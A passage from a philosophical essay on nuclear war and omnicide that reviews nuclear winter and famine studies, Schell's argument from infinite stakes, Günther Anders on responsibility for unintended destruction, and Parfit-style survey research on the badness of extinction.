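- Schell often introduced a worst case as a possibility and later wrote as if it were certain.

Martin expected about 4 billion survivors, most of them uninjured. He also thought that talk of extinction harmed the peace movement by encouraging despair. In *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (1984), the climate scientist Barrie Pittock complained that Martin's tone, in phrases such as "doomsday beliefs", was disrespectful to sincere and thoughtful people.

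Most of Martin's objections to Schell are sound. His own forecast was much weaker, because it assumed that any climate change would be slow enough for most people to avoid starvation.

### Nuclear winter

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires started by a nuclear war could darken the sky for months. Martin knew of their paper and accepted that a war in the northern summer might destroy a season's crops. In 1983 a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan modelled the smoke's effect on the climate and coined the term "nuclear winter".

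According to the theory, nuclear explosions would set cities alight, and the largest fires would send black soot high into the air. The soot would absorb sunlight and heat the air around it, which would make it rise further, into the stratosphere. No rain falls there to wash it out, so it can spread around the world and remain for years. The ground below would become dark, cold and dry.

Ellsberg had challenged Edward Teller's low estimate of the possible deaths. Teller answered that there were too many unknowns to say how a war would alter the climate. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, recounts that later studies in the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but kept the general conclusion. Research revived in 2007 with better models, which suggested that even the smaller arsenals left after the Cold War could cool the Earth as much as the last Ice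 Age did. The cooling would begin within weeks and be worst two or three years after the war, according to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview of the research.

Smoke would also change how much ultraviolet light reaches the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines simulations of a war between the United States and Russia. Ozone losses reach about 75%, slightly more than Schell's figure, partly because soot heats the stratosphere. Smaller warheads would therefore not remove the danger, as Martin had supposed they would. But the soot also blocks sunlight, so the most harmful ultraviolet light reaching the ground falls by about 90% within six months. It rises to about 40% above normal only in the eighth and ninth years.

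The researchers calculate that this would mean about 8,500 fewer deaths from skin cancer than usual over the first 15 years. Their figure leaves out the far greater number of people who would die of other causes. Nobody has yet measured what the later rise would do to crops and wildlife, so it is still unknown whether this part of Schell's fear is justified.

### Famine

In 2022 a team of ten climate and food researchers published estimates of how many people would starve. They began with six amounts of soot and used a climate model to calculate the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight. They fed these results into a model of four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) and a model of ocean fisheries. They then worked out how much food each country would have in the second year, assuming that stored food had run out and international food trade had stopped.

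The table shows three of their cases. The last column assumes that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough food to survive and everyone else none.

| War | Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
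| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war modelled, average temperatures over farmland fall by up to 14.8°C, and crops provide about 90% fewer calories by the third and fourth years. The weapons total 440 megatons, a small fraction of Schell's 20,000. The overkill calculation would put direct deaths from these weapons at about 3.7 billion, ten times the researchers' figure, and would not count deaths from famine.

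These estimates could be too high, because the researchers did not allow for farmers switching to hardier crops or for emergency foods that need little sunlight. The estimates could also be too low, because the models leave out killing frosts, radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser. The largest uncertainty is the amount of soot, which the researchers took as their starting point.

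### Assessments in 2025 and 2026

At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies independently reviewed this research in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (June 2025). The review committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate a death toll. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist today, and that some had assumed a country would fire its entire arsenal, when about half was more likely. The largest of the four scenarios it suggested for future studies has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as in the largest war the 2022 team modelled.

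The National Academies also warned that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the effects on society. The fires are among the least understood steps. Nobody knows exactly how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot it would produce or how high the soot would rise. Studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cause severe cooling. Ross reports that they disagree about how much would get there, and that the sceptics mostly work at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Their affiliation is a reason to examine their work closely, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

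Brian Toon, who worked on both the 1983 and the 2022 studies, lectured on the subject at Stanford University in October 2026. CISAC's announcement, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), notes that estimates of the dead range from none to "Earth's population". Toon thinks that climate change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the blasts, a number close to the whole population. He also complains that no US federal agency has set up a research programme to reduce the uncertainty.

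The next major assessment will come from the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel to study the effects of a nuclear war over days, weeks and decades, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The panel's report, planned for 2027, will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, published in November 2026 by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, describes the panel's work as still under way.

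Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, is one of the panel's deputy chairs. At its first meeting, he told reporters that science would show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). The research so far does not support that statement.

### Would enough people survive?

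The 2022 researchers used a world population of 6.7 billion. If 5.3 billion people starved, between 1.0 and 1.4 billion would be left after two years, depending on how many of the people killed in the explosions are also counted among the 5.3 billion. More would probably die later, because harvests would be even worse in the third and fourth years.

A population needs far fewer people than this to recover. Conservation biologists have long used a rule of thumb that 500 breeding adults can keep a species genetically healthy in the long run, though more cautious estimates for humans run to tens of thousands. The models show some of the smallest food losses in Australia and New Zealand. Even if people survived only in those two countries, there would be millions of them.

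Having enough survivors would not guarantee recovery. Survivors scattered in small groups might never meet, and they could die out from disease, fighting or the loss of basic skills. But humanity would go extinct only if every group died out, including those on islands far from the war.

Weapons designed to kill everyone might kill more people than existing ones would. In the 1950s the physicist Leo Szilard warned that hydrogen bombs surrounded with cobalt could spread long-lasting fallout worldwide. No state is known to have built such a device. An all-out war with existing weapons could kill most of humanity, but nobody has shown how it would kill the rest. On present evidence, such a war would risk omnicide but probably fall short of it.

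### Schell's argument from infinite stakes

Schell thought that a risk was enough. His argument has three steps:

1. Human extinction would be, "humanly speaking", an infinite loss.
2. A fraction of infinity is still infinity, so even a small chance of extinction is infinitely bad.
3. People must therefore treat nuclear weapons as though their use would certainly end the species.

The second step uses a common measure of risk, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing £100 counts as a loss of £10. But if the loss is infinite, the result is infinite whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion.

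Schell's rule would forbid far too much. A laboratory that stores dangerous viruses has some chance, however tiny, of releasing a plague that kills everyone, so the rule would forbid it. The rule would also forbid closing the laboratory, because a vaccine might then come too late to stop a natural plague from killing everyone. If every choice has an infinite expected loss, comparing expected losses can't help anyone choose between them.

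The same problem applies to Schell's own remedy, which was for the world to give up nuclear weapons. He pointed out in his second essay that nations could rebuild them, perhaps within months, so a disarmed world would still face some risk of extinction. By his arithmetic, that risk would be just as bad as the risk from 20,000 megatons ready to fire.

He did call the sum an "analogy", so he may have meant only that nobody should trade the survival of humanity for an ordinary political goal. That position is more reasonable, but it requires a way to separate serious risks from negligible ones, which makes the probability matter again.

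Treating extinction as certain could also lead to preventable deaths, because people who expect no survivors have no reason to store food or learn to grow it with little sunlight. Those preparations might save a great many people if a nuclear war left a billion or more survivors. Martin similarly complained that the peace movement had no plans for the aftermath of a nuclear war because so many of its members expected no one to survive.

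These objections don't refute the weaker claim that even a small chance of extinction can outweigh a much more likely disaster, which doesn't depend on infinite numbers. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, asked experts at a conference about the chance that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity this century. The median answer was 1%, which was only an informed guess. With more than eight billion people now alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone is equivalent, on average, to over 80 million deaths. This is more than were killed in the Second World War, even without counting people not yet born. At one chance in a thousand, the figure would still be over eight million.

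Anyone who defends deterrence has to weigh the lives it saves against figures like these.

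## Deciding who is responsible: Anders on destruction that nobody intends

As far as anyone knows, no government has built nuclear weapons to kill everyone. If a nuclear war ended humanity, the people involved would probably have had ordinary aims, such as deterring an enemy, obeying an order or keeping a job in a weapons plant. It is hard to say who would be responsible for a result that none of them wanted. Günther Anders worked on this problem for more than thirty years.

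Anders (1956) set out his view in a long essay on the bomb in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings"). The American magazine Dissent printed an extract that year as *Reflections on the H Bomb*. He condensed the argument for a Frankfurt newspaper in 1957 as *Commandments in the Atomic Age*. In February 1959 he left his *Theses for the Atomic Age* with students in West Berlin, and they appeared in English in 1962. Even so, the historian Jason Dawsey (2026) describes him as long neglected in the English-speaking world.

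Anders exaggerated on purpose. He explained that people constantly played down the bomb, so a true description had to overstate it by as much as they understated it. Van Munster and Sylvest (2019) call this his "philosophy of exaggeration" in *Appetite for destruction*. It makes his claims hard to test, because readers have to decide which ones he meant literally.

### From each person to everyone at once

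Anders divided history into three ages and gave each a sentence as its title:

1. All men are mortal.
2. All men are exterminable.
3. Mankind as a whole is exterminable.

In the first age, people expected to die of natural causes and expected the human world to outlast them. The second age came with dictatorship, total war and above all the Nazi death camps. Killing became so normal that a natural death looked like a privilege. Anders wrote that Abel, whom his brother murdered, had replaced Adam as the model of a mortal man. He thought that if the guards had hung the words "All men are mortal" over the gas chambers instead of the sign for showers, prisoners and guards alike would have laughed in scorn.

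The third sentence does not follow from the second. Every runner in a race may be able to win, but they can't all win. Similarly, it may be possible to kill any given person but not to kill everyone. Earlier disasters always left survivors, and Anders gave Noah and Lot as examples. He believed the hydrogen bomb had removed this last protection.

Anders claimed that all experts agreed the existing bombs could already wipe out the world. Later research has not shown that even the much larger arsenals of the 1980s could do so. The third sentence would be safer if it said that mankind may be exterminable. This change would barely weaken his account of responsibility, which applies just as well to people who run a risk.

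The second sentence has a different weakness, because the phrase "all men" leaves out that the Nazis set out to murder the Jews in particular. Anders knew this. He was Jewish and wrote that pure chance had saved him from becoming a victim. He generalised because he was interested in the method, which could be used against any group.

In his account, the method also connects Auschwitz with Hiroshima. In both cases, large organisations divided the killing into tasks that ordinary people could carry out as a job. But the Nazi leaders wanted their victims dead, whereas a nuclear war could end mankind without anyone wanting that outcome.

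### What people can make and what they can imagine

Anders's main explanation is the Promethean gap, which he named after the Titan who gave fire to humans in Greek myth. Human abilities such as making, thinking, imagining, feeling and taking responsibility each have their own limit. Technology has greatly extended what people can make, but their other abilities have hardly grown. A government can easily plan the destruction of a city, but the planners can picture the result only as a blur of smoke, blood and rubble, and they can feel even less than they can picture. Anders roughly estimated that we can kill thousands of people, imagine perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent of killing one at most.

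Anders saw no defect in the gap itself, since different abilities have different uses, but he thought it became dangerous when it grew so wide that a deed no longer stirred any feeling that might stop it. Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal when it is too weak to notice. Anders added the "supraliminal", a stimulus too large to produce a reaction. The feelings that usually restrain violence therefore weaken as the violence grows: "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance." Anders tells of an interviewer who asked a bomber airman what he had thought about during his flight. The airman said he couldn't stop thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator.

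Anders called the result blindness to the apocalypse, and he also gave it historical causes. He argued that generations of belief in progress had made it hard for people to take a bad ending seriously. Earlier Christians, who feared the Last Judgement, had been better prepared. Specialisation added to the blindness, because citizens assumed that the bomb was other people's responsibility. When eighteen leading West German physicists publicly opposed nuclear arms for their country in 1957, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told them that the matter was outside their competence. Anders replied that no one was competent to decide whether humanity should survive, so no one could claim a monopoly on the decision.

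Anders's basic observation is good. Psychologists have since found a similar pattern in experiments on charity, in which people often give more to one named child than to thousands described by a statistic.

But the gap explains less than Anders wanted it to. People can know that an act would be terrible without feeling a matching terror. An engineer designing a bridge doesn't need to picture each traveller drowning, because she works to a safety margin and inspectors check her figures. American planners likewise didn't need to mourn the 600 million deaths they expected from their war plans to see that something was wrong with the plans. Anders would have answered that such knowledge is close to ignorance, because it leaves people unmoved. That lack of feeling may explain why officials carried on, but it doesn't show that they were unable to stop.

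Anders's remedy was to train the imagination until it caught up. He compared this to stretching exercises and admitted that he could give no instructions for it. He also told readers to have the courage to be afraid. But fear can also increase the danger, and fear of a Soviet attack was one reason the United States built so many bombs. Anders partly answered this objection in the *Theses*, where he asked people to fear for everyone, including future generations, in a way that would drive them into the streets and not under their beds.

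### How work hides its result

Anders thought that modern work trains people not to ask what their work is for. An employee in a large firm helps to make a product but has no say over its purpose and often never sees it finished. The firm expects him to be conscientious about his own task and regards the morality of the product as none of his business. Anders called such work "medial" because the worker is neither fully active nor merely passive.

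People had been puzzled that many defendants in the trials for crimes against humanity seemed hurt, or even indignant, at being held personally responsible. Anders's explanation was that they had joined in as they would have at any other workplace, and that they thought of joining in as good behaviour. In his harsh phrase, the employee in the death camp had not "acted" but worked. He stressed that he meant not to excuse these men, but to show that the conditions that produced them had survived the war, in Detroit as much as in Stalingrad.

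A nuclear attack would divide the work even further. Scientists, factory workers, clerks, commanders and crews would each complete a small step, but none of them would have taken the step that ended the world. Anders made this point with the line "Dirt divided by a thousand is clean," one of the proverbs he invented for an imaginary country called Molussia.

He also expected machines to take over part of the decision. In 1956 he described computers as oracles to which officials could hand their responsibility and then disown the result. He objected that a machine weighing gains against losses can work only with finite quantities, so it has to give human survival a finite value, as it does everything else. Like Schell's argument from infinite stakes, this objection leaves no way to compare two risky policies.

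In the *Theses*, Anders added that "triggering" was replacing even work. A worker feels the effort, whereas pressing a button takes almost none, and the first button may start a chain of others. The person who presses it is far from the people who die, and because neither side sees the other, neither has anyone in particular to hate. When Anders visited Hiroshima in 1958, he noticed that the survivors seldom spoke of those who had bombed them, and did so with little hatred. He predicted that a nuclear war would involve less hatred than any war before it. Governments might still manufacture hatred for propaganda, but they would have to direct it at nearby scapegoats.

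Anders convincingly explains how people could take part in killing everyone without wanting to, but his account is less convincing as a general theory of mass murder. German forces and their helpers shot about two million of the Jews they murdered, often at close range, where they could see what they were doing. So although distance makes killing easier, removing the distance would not reliably prevent it.

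### Letters to a pilot and to Eichmann's son

On 3 June 1959 Anders wrote to a stranger, Claude Eatherly, a former US Air Force major in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. Eatherly had flown a weather plane to Hiroshima ahead of the bomber and signalled that conditions were suitable. After the war he got into trouble with the law and spent long periods in hospital, and newspapers presented him as a man broken by guilt. The two corresponded until 1961.

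Anders saw Eatherly as the clearest case of someone who had become "guiltlessly guilty". Eatherly had done a routine job whose result he could not take in. "How should one repent 200,000?" Anders asked in a letter that Compact quotes. He regarded Eatherly's distress as a sign of moral health, since most people in Eatherly's position had gone back to normal life. In the *Theses*, Anders counted him among the victims of the bombing.

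That last claim goes too far, because Eatherly survived. His story is also less certain than Anders believed. In 1964 the American journalist William Bradford Huie argued that the guilt-stricken pilot was largely a legend. If Huie was right, we can learn little about remorse from Eatherly, but he is still a good example of divided labour, because nobody disputes what he did that morning.

Anders addressed his other well-known letter to Klaus Eichmann, whose father Adolf had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Israel hanged Adolf Eichmann in 1962, and two years later Anders published the letter as a short book, *Wir Eichmannsöhne* ("We Sons of Eichmann"). The title means that everyone now lives in the kind of world that made Eichmann possible, where people serve large systems whose effects they cannot picture. Anders invited Klaus to break with his father and join the movement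 against nuclear weapons.

But Anders did not accept the gap as an excuse for the father. Unlike a worker who sees only one step, Adolf Eichmann knew the purpose of the whole operation and helped to plan it. Anders added that if a man tries to picture the deaths of millions and can't, that failure can itself serve as a warning to stop.

The cases of Eatherly and Eichmann fit awkwardly with the sayings about nobody having done it. Eatherly apparently blamed himself, although he knew little and had little power, while Eichmann, who knew a great deal, blamed his superiors. Anders judged the two men very differently, based on what each knew and what he could have changed.

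### Whether having the bomb is already an act

Anders argued that the bomb is not a weapon in the usual sense, because it is not a means to an end. A means stops mattering once its end is reached, but he held that even the bomb's smallest effect would be larger than any political or military aim and would destroy that aim along with everything else.

Anders concluded that the bomb was in use all the time. Its owner does not have to make a threat, since everyone knows what the bomb can do. Owning it would amount to blackmail, he wrote, even if the owner were Saint Francis. The blackmail extends to everyone, including the owner's own population, because nobody can confine the bomb's effects to the enemy. He argued that the tests were also real uses of the bomb. A true experiment stays inside the laboratory, but fallout spread around the world, and the tests had real victims, such as Aikichi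 Kuboyama, the Japanese fisherman who died after the Castle Bravo test.

From this Anders drew the rule that people should own only things whose built-in principles they could accept as their own. He modelled it on Immanuel Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. An official who examines his conscience may find nothing very wrong, but if he examines the bomb, according to the *Commandments*, he will find the spirit of Herostratus, the Greek who burned down a famous temple to be remembered.

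The argument about blackmail is the best part of Anders's case. A missile on high alert, with a target already assigned, is part of a standing threat even if nobody mentions it. But possession alone is not always a threat. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before telling the world, so it could not have used them to blackmail people who did not know they existed.

The claim that the bomb can't be a means is much weaker. The United States used two atomic bombs in 1945 to end a war, and the war ended. Whatever one thinks of the killing, the bombs did not destroy the victory. Anders's description could apply to an all-out war with thousands of warheads, but he applied it to the bomb as such.

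His rule about possession also demands something he thought impossible. In the *Commandments*, he pointed out that destroying every bomb would not remove the knowledge of how to build one, so humanity will always "have" the bomb in some sense. He concluded that the real goal must be never to use it, and that people would have to renew this decision every day. This goal is more realistic than the rule, but it gives up part of the claim that having the bomb and using it are the same.

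Anders kept broadening the idea. In *Ten theses on Chernobyl*, a 1986 speech to a congress of physicians, he greeted his audience as "contemporaries of the end times". According to the Spanish edition's editors, he now rejected any distinction between military and peaceful nuclear energy and called both bombs and power stations nuclear terrorism. This is hard to reconcile with his insistence thirty years earlier that the bomb was the only thing of its kind, because a power station, however dangerous, is plainly a means to something.

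### Annihilism and the second death

Anders called the outlook behind the bomb "annihilism", a blend of "annihilation" and "nihilism". He traced nihilism to nineteenth-century Russia, where people raised in a religious world suddenly met modern science. Some of them concluded that if everything was only nature, nothing had a purpose and nothing was forbidden. Anders thought the bomb took this indifference to its extreme, because it would destroy anything and anyone alike.

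Scholars disagree slightly about where to locate annihilism. Grelz (2026), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, describes it as a Western attitude that appears in the risks political leaders take, whom Anders called the "lords of the bomb". Van Munster and Sylvest use the word for the nuclear condition as a whole. In the *Theses*, Anders attributed it to the weapons and imagined the principle they would state if they could speak.

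His own version best explains how annihilism could exist without annihilists. He granted that the lords of the bomb were probably decent people in private life, but he thought their decency didn't count because it had no influence on what they owned. Many of these leaders, however, wanted their countries to survive and believed that the bomb would help. Calling them nihilists confuses the possible effect of their policy with its purpose. The word more accurately describes the weapon's effects, which make no distinction between people.

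Anders also thought that the end of humanity would harm people who are already dead. He pictured earlier generations as passengers on a ship. Each expected to die on board, but the ship would sail on and the living would remember some of the dead. If the ship sinks, nobody is left to remember anyone. The dead then suffer a "second death", after which it is as though they had never lived. Schell later used the same phrase for the death of mankind itself.

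The preacher in Ecclesiastes laments that everything passes. Anders thought that things that pass have at least existed. In the *Commandments*, he wrote that humanity now faces a door with the inscription "Nothing will have been." If humanity were destroyed, the past and the future would merge into one nothingness, because no one would be there to tell them apart.

Taken literally, this is false. If humanity disappeared tomorrow, it would still be true that Mozart wrote operas. Memory can't be what makes a life real, since almost everyone who lived five thousand years ago has been forgotten but still lived.

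The image of the ship contains a better argument. Many people work for things they expect to outlast them, such as a family, a language, a cure or a better law. Extinction would end all these projects, including those begun by people long dead. It would also end the influence of forgotten people, whose descendants and discoveries are still here. This would be a loss even though the past would not change.

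### Crime or disaster

Neither the *Commandments* nor the *Theses* proposes a new legal offence. Anders's writing on the bomb concerns moral guilt. He did not use the word "globocide" in either text, but wrote of annihilation, the apocalypse and mankind's self-extinction. He was willing to borrow the form of a trial, and in 1967 he took part in the unofficial tribunal, named after Bertrand Russell and Jean-Paul Sartre, that examined American conduct in the Vietnam War.

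Anders gave two answers to that question. In the *Commandments*, he accused his contemporaries of "criminal negligence", because they knew that their actions reached far into the future but behaved as if they did not. In the 1956 essay, he was harsher, writing that beyond a certain scale of harm, we should judge people as if they had intended whatever they threaten or cause. This reverses the legal principle that doubt favours the accused. He wanted to apply this standard only to the extreme case of the bomb, and only if others kept showing the people responsible what they were doing, so that they had a chance to stop.

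The harsher answer ignores a distinction that matters in practice. A leader who wanted everyone dead would launch at the first opportunity, but one who keeps nuclear weapons because he believes they prevent war can be persuaded by evidence that they do not. Treating both as would-be killers of mankind makes it harder to know how to deal with either. It also gives a government little moral credit for cutting its arsenal or taking missiles off alert, since Anders's charge applies until the weapons are gone.

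Anders could hold people responsible for the destruction of humanity without claiming that anyone intended it. People already recognise a kind of wrong between deliberate harm and bad luck. If a driver speeds past a school and kills a child, people blame him even if he hoped no child would step into the road, because he knew the risk and took it. Leaders who keep thousands of warheads ready to fire, after scientists have warned them what might follow, are in a similar position. How far they are to blame depends on how large the risk is, what they gain by taking it and whether they had a safer choice.

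A war that began with a faulty sensor would fit the same description. The false alarm itself would be a disaster, in the sense that nobody chose it. But people chose to build a system in which a false alarm could kill hundreds of millions, and they would be responsible for that choice even if they never expected the war.

### Whether blaming everyone excuses the leaders

Anders constantly wrote "we", as in his claims that we make the bomb, we are blind, and we are smaller than ourselves. A reader could conclude that humanity as a whole is guilty and that no particular person therefore bears much responsibility.

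In the 1956 essay, Anders called talk of the "suicide of mankind" a splendid alibi, because it turns everyone into a possible accomplice and leaves no one actually guilty. He pointed out that most people had never wanted, planned or made the bomb. He was not entirely consistent, since the *Theses* warn of "collective suicide", but there he was speaking of citizens who give up their right to interfere.

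A passage by Anders, reprinted in the German monthly Blätter (2025), helps to explain the "we". He wrote that the bomb had truly united humanity, as religions and empires never had, because what can strike everyone concerns everyone. On this reading, people are united as possible victims, but they do not all share the guilt of those who built or control the weapons.

Anders did not consider victims wholly innocent, because people who know what the bomb means become guilty if they fail to warn others. He rejected the comforting idea that what people can't change is none of their business. He suspected that many Germans had known about the camps without letting the knowledge matter to them.

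In the *Commandments*, Anders seems to excuse the leaders again. He wrote that their incompetence was not their fault, since nobody can be blamed for the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine. The two positions are compatible if people are blameless for the gap but responsible for what they do about it. A president did not choose to have a limited imagination, but if he knows it is limited, he can refuse to rely on it.

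Anders has no scale of blame. The obvious one is how much a person knows and how much he could prevent, which is the test Anders used for Eatherly and Eichmann. By this standard, a farmer in a country without nuclear weapons bears very little blame. A worker in a warhead factory bears more, and could at least look for another job. Anders's picture of a thousand small steps is misleading for the United States, because the president alone can order a nuclear attack, and that step is far larger than the others.

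A long chain of command spreads out responsibility, as Anders feared, but it also gives more people a chance to stop an attack. On the submarine B-59, the captain ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared, but it was not launched.

Van Munster and Sylvest move the discussion away from individuals. They read Anders as a critic in the Marxist tradition who believed that nuclear weapons could not be understood apart from the consumer societies that produced them. In such societies, people carry out specialised tasks and lose sight of the whole. If this is right, blaming the leaders will not be enough, because their successors will come from the same workplaces. The practical difficulty is that, although treaties can limit warheads, nobody knows how to run a modern economy without specialised work. Anders admitted that he could not imagine such an economy either.

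Anders did not become milder with age. In 1987 he caused a scandal in West Germany by arguing that people under nuclear threat had a right to defend themselves with violence against those who threatened them. Whatever is wrong with that conclusion, it shows he did not think everyone was equally to blame.

### Jaspers and Jonas

Karl Jaspers, another German philosopher, also called for a new ethics in response to the bomb, first in a 1956 radio lecture and then in a book. By Anders's account, Jaspers held that only the threat of total destruction could keep totalitarian rule in check. Anders replied that the threat was itself totalitarian, because it turned the whole earth into a concentration camp with no way out. His better reply was that political systems can change, whereas extinction is permanent. Several dictatorships have fallen since. The two dangers are therefore not equal, though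 a small risk of extinction might still be preferable to near-certain tyranny.

Hans Jonas was closer to Anders. The two met as students in Edmund Husserl's seminar in the 1920s and remained friends for life. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas told people to act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Like Anders, he thought fear could help people see what is at stake.

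Grelz asks whether Anders influenced Jonas and Jaspers. There is good evidence that he influenced Jonas, who wrote to him before publishing a collection of essays in 1974 to apologise for coming so close to his arguments. Anders answered that he was proud of Jonas, as a son is proud of his father. There is no such evidence for Jaspers. Anders once asked Hannah Arendt to point out one of his articles to Jaspers, but nobody knows whether she did, and Jaspers had written about humanity's approaching ruin before the bomb existed. Grelz concludes that the idea of global responsibility developed along at least two separate paths.

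Jonas's rule is easier to apply than Anders's. Under Jonas's rule, people judge an action by its effects, which they can investigate, whereas Anders asked for the hidden principle of a thing. Jonas's rule also covers unintended harm without requiring anyone to pretend that it was intended. Because of the word "genuine", the rule also excludes a future in which people survive only as slaves or as something less than human.

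The rule leaves open who is owed this duty. If humanity ended, the future people Jonas wanted to protect would never exist, and it is not obvious that anyone can wrong a person who never exists.

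## Deciding who is wronged: Schell and the people never born

Jonathan Schell addressed this difficulty in "The Second Death", the middle essay of *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He asked readers to imagine two catastrophes. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions of people, but a few million survive and their descendants may one day repopulate the earth. In the second, a substance escapes into the environment and makes everyone sterile but does no other harm. People live out their lives, but no more children are born, and humanity eventually dies out.

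Schell concluded that the end of mankind is a separate loss from the deaths of everyone alive, and "in a sense even huger", because it cancels all future generations. He called it the second death, a phrase Anders had applied to people already dead. Extinction by nuclear war would cause both losses at once, and Schell feared that people overwhelmed by the deaths of the living would not notice the loss of future generations.

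Releasing Schell's imagined sterilising substance would not be omnicide, because it would kill nobody. But if humanity's gradual disappearance is bad in itself, then omnicide is bad for that reason as well as for the killing. The example separates extinction from other harms less well than Schell intended, because many people want children and would suffer if they could not have them. A better test is a world in which everyone freely decides not to have children.

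### Peace, 99% dead and 100% dead

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit separated the two losses in another way. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and 99% dead than between 99% and 100%. He thought the second difference was far bigger because, as The Psychologist explains, even a tiny number of survivors could carry on civilisation for millions of years.

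Schubert, Caviola and Faber (*The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They replaced the nuclear wars with unspecified catastrophes, and lowered the deaths in the smaller one from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable. This should also have made the second gap look bigger, because the first gap now contained only four times as many deaths as the second, down from 99 times in Parfit's version.

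Each participant saw one of five versions:

- **Control:** the three outcomes and nothing else.
- **Zebras:** the catastrophes kill zebras instead of people.
- **Sterilisation:** the catastrophes leave 80% or 100% of people unable to have children but kill nobody.
- **Reminder:** the control version, plus a note asking people to consider the long-term consequences and pointing out that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.
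- **Utopia:** unless everyone dies, humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or depression.

The researchers also gave the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who thought the most important cause was reducing the risk of human extinction and similar disasters. The table shows how many thought the second gap was bigger.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing the risk |
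|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out anyone who did not rank "no catastrophe" as best and "everyone dies" as worst. This excluded 17% of the British control group and 34% of the students' control group, some of whom may have thought extinction was not the worst outcome.

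Parfit was right about what most people think. The sterilisation results give some support to Schell's suspicion that mass death distracts people from the loss of those who will never be born. In Britain, twice as many participants found extinction uniquely bad when the scenario involved sterilisation instead of killing. In the United States the difference was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. However, participants compared sterilising 80% of people with sterilising everyone, and did not compare Schell's two catastrophes with each other.

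Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. This is plausible, though participants may also have guessed from the reminder which answer the researchers expected. The utopia version is harder to interpret, because participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Those who changed their minds may have been thinking of lost happiness, lost culture or both.

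Later research has repeated a simpler part of the study, in which 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found 69% and 66% in two American samples and 70% in a Chinese one. Fewer than one in ten in any sample called extinction good, and the rest chose neither. The team did not repeat the comparison of gaps. Given a list of possible reasons, Americans most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying, so people do recognise losses beyond the deaths when shown them.

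A survey can't establish whether extinction is uniquely bad, but people's answers change so much with the wording that neither side can simply appeal to what everyone already believes.

### What crime, and against whom?

Schell saw that it was hard to describe the second loss as a wrong. To kill a person is murder, he wrote, "but what crime is it to cancel the numberless multitude of unconceived people?" He asked who the victims of this crime would be, which law it would violate and which court could judge it. He was also unsure whether to picture the unborn as queuing in a "fore-life" or as no more than a pinch of chemicals in our reproductive organs.

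Schell began his answer with the difference between death and extinction rather than by naming a law or a court. Death ends a life that has begun, whereas extinction stops new lives from beginning. Each person dies individually, but everyone shares the ability to produce new generations. Schell therefore thought that to understand extinction, people need to look beyond their own danger and ask what the world they share with others means to them.

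Schell took his account of that shared world from Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). Arendt distinguished the private realm of a person's feelings and thoughts, which ends at death, from a "common world" of institutions, cities, art and science. People enter the common world at birth and leave it behind when they die. It lasts because they can see and hear the same things in public and pass them on. Schell also quoted the critic Lewis Mumford's remark that Descartes could not have written "I think" without the cooperation of countless people before him.

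The common world links generations that never meet. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, called society a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. He feared that the French revolutionaries would squander in a few years what their ancestors had built over centuries. Schell argued that even if Burke was right, the French who inherited less still existed, whereas nuclear weapons threaten both the inheritance and the people who would receive it.

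Finally, Schell argued that mankind is the source of all the value we know of, because calling a tool useful, a law just or a painting beautiful assumes that somebody exists to use it, live under it or look at it, and that no human standard can measure mankind's worth. He dismissed asking how an alien or a god would judge the loss, because imagining such a judge adds a survivor. It follows that no ideal could justify extinction. Destroying mankind for the sake of liberty or justice would be like burning down a house to redecorate the living room, because those ideals need living people.

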